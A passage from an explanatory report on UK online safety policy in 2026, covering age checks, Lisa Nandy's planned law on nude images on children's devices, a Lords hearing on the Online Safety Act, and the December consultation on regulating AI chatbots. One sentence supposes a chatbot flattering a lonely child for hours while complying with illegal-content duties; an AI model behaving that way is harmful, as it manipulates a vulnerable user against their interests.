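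DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, said many adults would not need a new check to use social media, for example because their account was more than 16 years old or had a credit card connected to it. It said Ofcom would set out methods of proving that someone is over 16 that are "accurate, robust, reliable, and fair". These standards mainly cover how well a check works, so a company could meet them and still store passports carelessly, which was the risk the group wanted a new scheme to prevent.

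Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* concluded that highly effective age checks work "when implemented properly". It covers pornography, social media and dating services, mainly in the six months after July 2025. The report supports the charities' case that checks can protect children but doesn't address the privacy objection.

### Lisa Nandy's statement of 8 September

By September, online safety had moved to DCMS under Lisa Nandy. Her first major decision was to introduce a new law on nude images. According to Hansard, she told MPs on 8 September that it would require major technology companies to build protections into children's phones and tablets. The law would also require apps that children use to stop them seeing or sharing nudity.

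In June the government had given companies three months to show how they would do this voluntarily. Nandy said Apple and Google had made significant commitments but that these did "not meet the scale of this crisis". She also said she would reconsider whether the law was necessary if companies developed solutions in the meantime.

This was close to what the children's charities had asked for. Blocking nude images on children's devices was one of the IWF's three priorities in the consultation. The IWF's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026), written with other organisations, also lists it, alongside regulating chatbots and companion services. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) The NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) reports that parliamentarians pressed Apple and Google to introduce the same technology urgently.

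Nandy did not mention chatbots in her statement. The rule for apps might still affect some of them, since a chatbot app that generates nude pictures would give a child access to nudity. That will depend on how ministers define the apps.

The Conservatives had raised a privacy concern about the policy in June, asking Kendall to rule out using such tools to scan images on adults' phones. Nandy spoke of protections for children and of "underage devices", but did not give that assurance in her statement. This policy also depends on age checks, because a phone must identify its owner as a child before it can treat the owner differently.

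### Should Parliament replace the Online Safety Act?

Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation had asked Starmer in February for a new Online Safety Act. On 3 November the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had helped to shape the existing act whether it needed fundamental reform. They were Kidron; Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary; Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law; and Damian Collins, who had chaired Parliament's committee on the draft bill. Neither the witnesses nor the members had yet had a chance to correct the committee's transcript.

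The committee's chair began by citing Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's safety duties took effect. Wright replied that the Act could still achieve its aims. He thought new harms might be appearing as fast as companies dealt with old ones, but he mainly blamed Ofcom for doing less than the Act allows.

His explanation about new harms is possible but hard to test, because nobody knows how much harmful content children would have seen without the Act. He also acknowledged that he was not impartial, since he had been the minister responsible for the plans that led to the Act.

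Woods also wanted to keep the Act. She said that trying to bring in something entirely new would take time and give companies less reason to comply with the current rules. Enforcement had only just begun, and according to Woodhouse, the Act will not be fully in operation until mid-2027. Kendall had told MPs that the Act took eight years from first idea to implementation, so children could wait years for a replacement.

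Wright and Woods disagree with the Molly Rose Foundation less than this suggests. The foundation wanted a general duty of care, and both witnesses defended the Act because they believe it already rests on one. Wright said a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. The government's ban on sexual role-play is an item on such a list, and it came after the companies had built the products.

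The internet lawyer Graham Smith is less hopeful. He argues that the Act's foundations are defective and questions whether a list of repairs can fix it. He thinks Parliament may otherwise alternate between giving Ofcom flexibility and telling it exactly what to do. Both sides already have such lists. The Online Safety Network, which Woods advises, has ten proposals, and Open Rights Group published a 41-point report in 2025.

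Collins said the Act requires platforms to look for illegal content and prevent people from reaching it, but that Ofcom had told the committee no such proactive duty exists. If Ofcom applied the same view to chatbots, the illegal content duties would achieve little. Other users may see and report an illegal post on a social network, but a person who privately asks a chatbot for an illegal image is unlikely to complain about receiving one.

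Woods had noticed a related weakness in Ofcom's codes of practice, which concentrate on measures the Act mentions, such as removing content and checking ages. Removing a chatbot's answer does little good once the user, the only person in the conversation, has read it. The regulations would need to make companies prevent chatbots from giving illegal answers.

### The consultation of 8 December

DCMS opened its consultation on the chatbot power on 8 December, more than seven months after Parliament granted it. The consultation will close on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

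The government proposes to create a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. According to Reuters, it wants to address risks including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

DCMS is asking which services the rules should cover and what companies should have to do. As well as chatbots, it is considering image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators and reports that ministers are considering targeted exemptions.

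One of Kidron's complaints was that the regulations might be much narrower than the government's clause. By December the government had addressed this by proposing to include a wide variety of generative AI, although the exemptions could still exclude much of it.

The government had not addressed her other main complaint, because the new duties would cover only illegal content. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said parents should not be left guessing what a chatbot tells their child "behind a closed door", but a company could comply fully with the duties even if its chatbot flattered a lonely child for hours.

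DCMS described the new duties as assessing and reducing risk. This focus on prevention suggests that ministers have a wider duty in mind than the one Collins said Ofcom recognises. DCMS did not say in its announcement how the rules would treat intent, the problem that the Molly Rose Foundation had identified in February and the Liberal Democrats had taken up in the Lords.

In July, DSIT promised to "act swiftly" to close the loophole. The duties will almost certainly begin more than a year after the February announcement, because ministers must first consider the responses, draft the regulations and win a vote in each House. Ofcom may then need time to write guidance for a type of service it has not regulated before. Because ministers did not plan to lay regulations until 2027, the Crime and Policing Act required them to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December.

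### The main demands and their outcomes

The table gives the position on 8 December 2026. "Partly met" includes measures that the government had firmly promised but not yet put into force.

| Demand | Who wanted it | Outcome | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content duties for all chatbots | Most children's charities | Partly met | Ministers have the power but no regulations | DCMS |
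| Cover for legal harms | 5Rights, Children's Commissioner, Kidron, Liberal Democrats | Partly met | Ban on sexual features and compulsory breaks announced, for under-18s only | DSIT |
| Criminal liability for chatbot companies | Kidron, McGlynn and colleagues | Not met | Government plans to rely on Ofcom's investigations and fines | DCMS |
| Redress for parents | Kidron | Not met | Parents promised advice, but no new complaints route | DSIT |
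| Limits on ministers' powers | Open Rights Group, Liberal Democrats, Conservative peers | Not met | Ministers can still amend the Act by regulations | CMS |
| Regulated age checks | Open Rights Group, age-check companies' trade body | Not met | Ofcom to define effective methods, but no new privacy scheme | DCMS |
| New Online Safety Act | Molly Rose Foundation | Not met | Government is still implementing the 2023 Act | Woodhouse |
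| Social media ban for under-16s | Conservatives | Partly met | Announced, to start in spring 2027 | DCMS |
| No limits on VPNs | Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group | Met | Ministers decided against a ban or age checks, but will review this | DSIT |

The verdict on ministers' powers is the most debatable. Lord Hanson promised in April to share draft regulations. Doing so could improve the regulations, but it would not limit what ministers may put in them. By December the government had not published a draft, so the promise was untested.

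The rules on redress could change soonest. The consultation asks what AI companies should have to do, so ministers could use the 2027 regulations to require these companies to accept complaints about illegal content, as social networks must.

Criminal liability would be harder to add. Section 216A may allow ministers to create an offence by regulations, but they opposed the offences Kidron proposed, and DCMS did not mention prosecution in December. Nandy's law on children's devices will need a bill, which peers could try to amend if its scope is wide enough to include chatbots.
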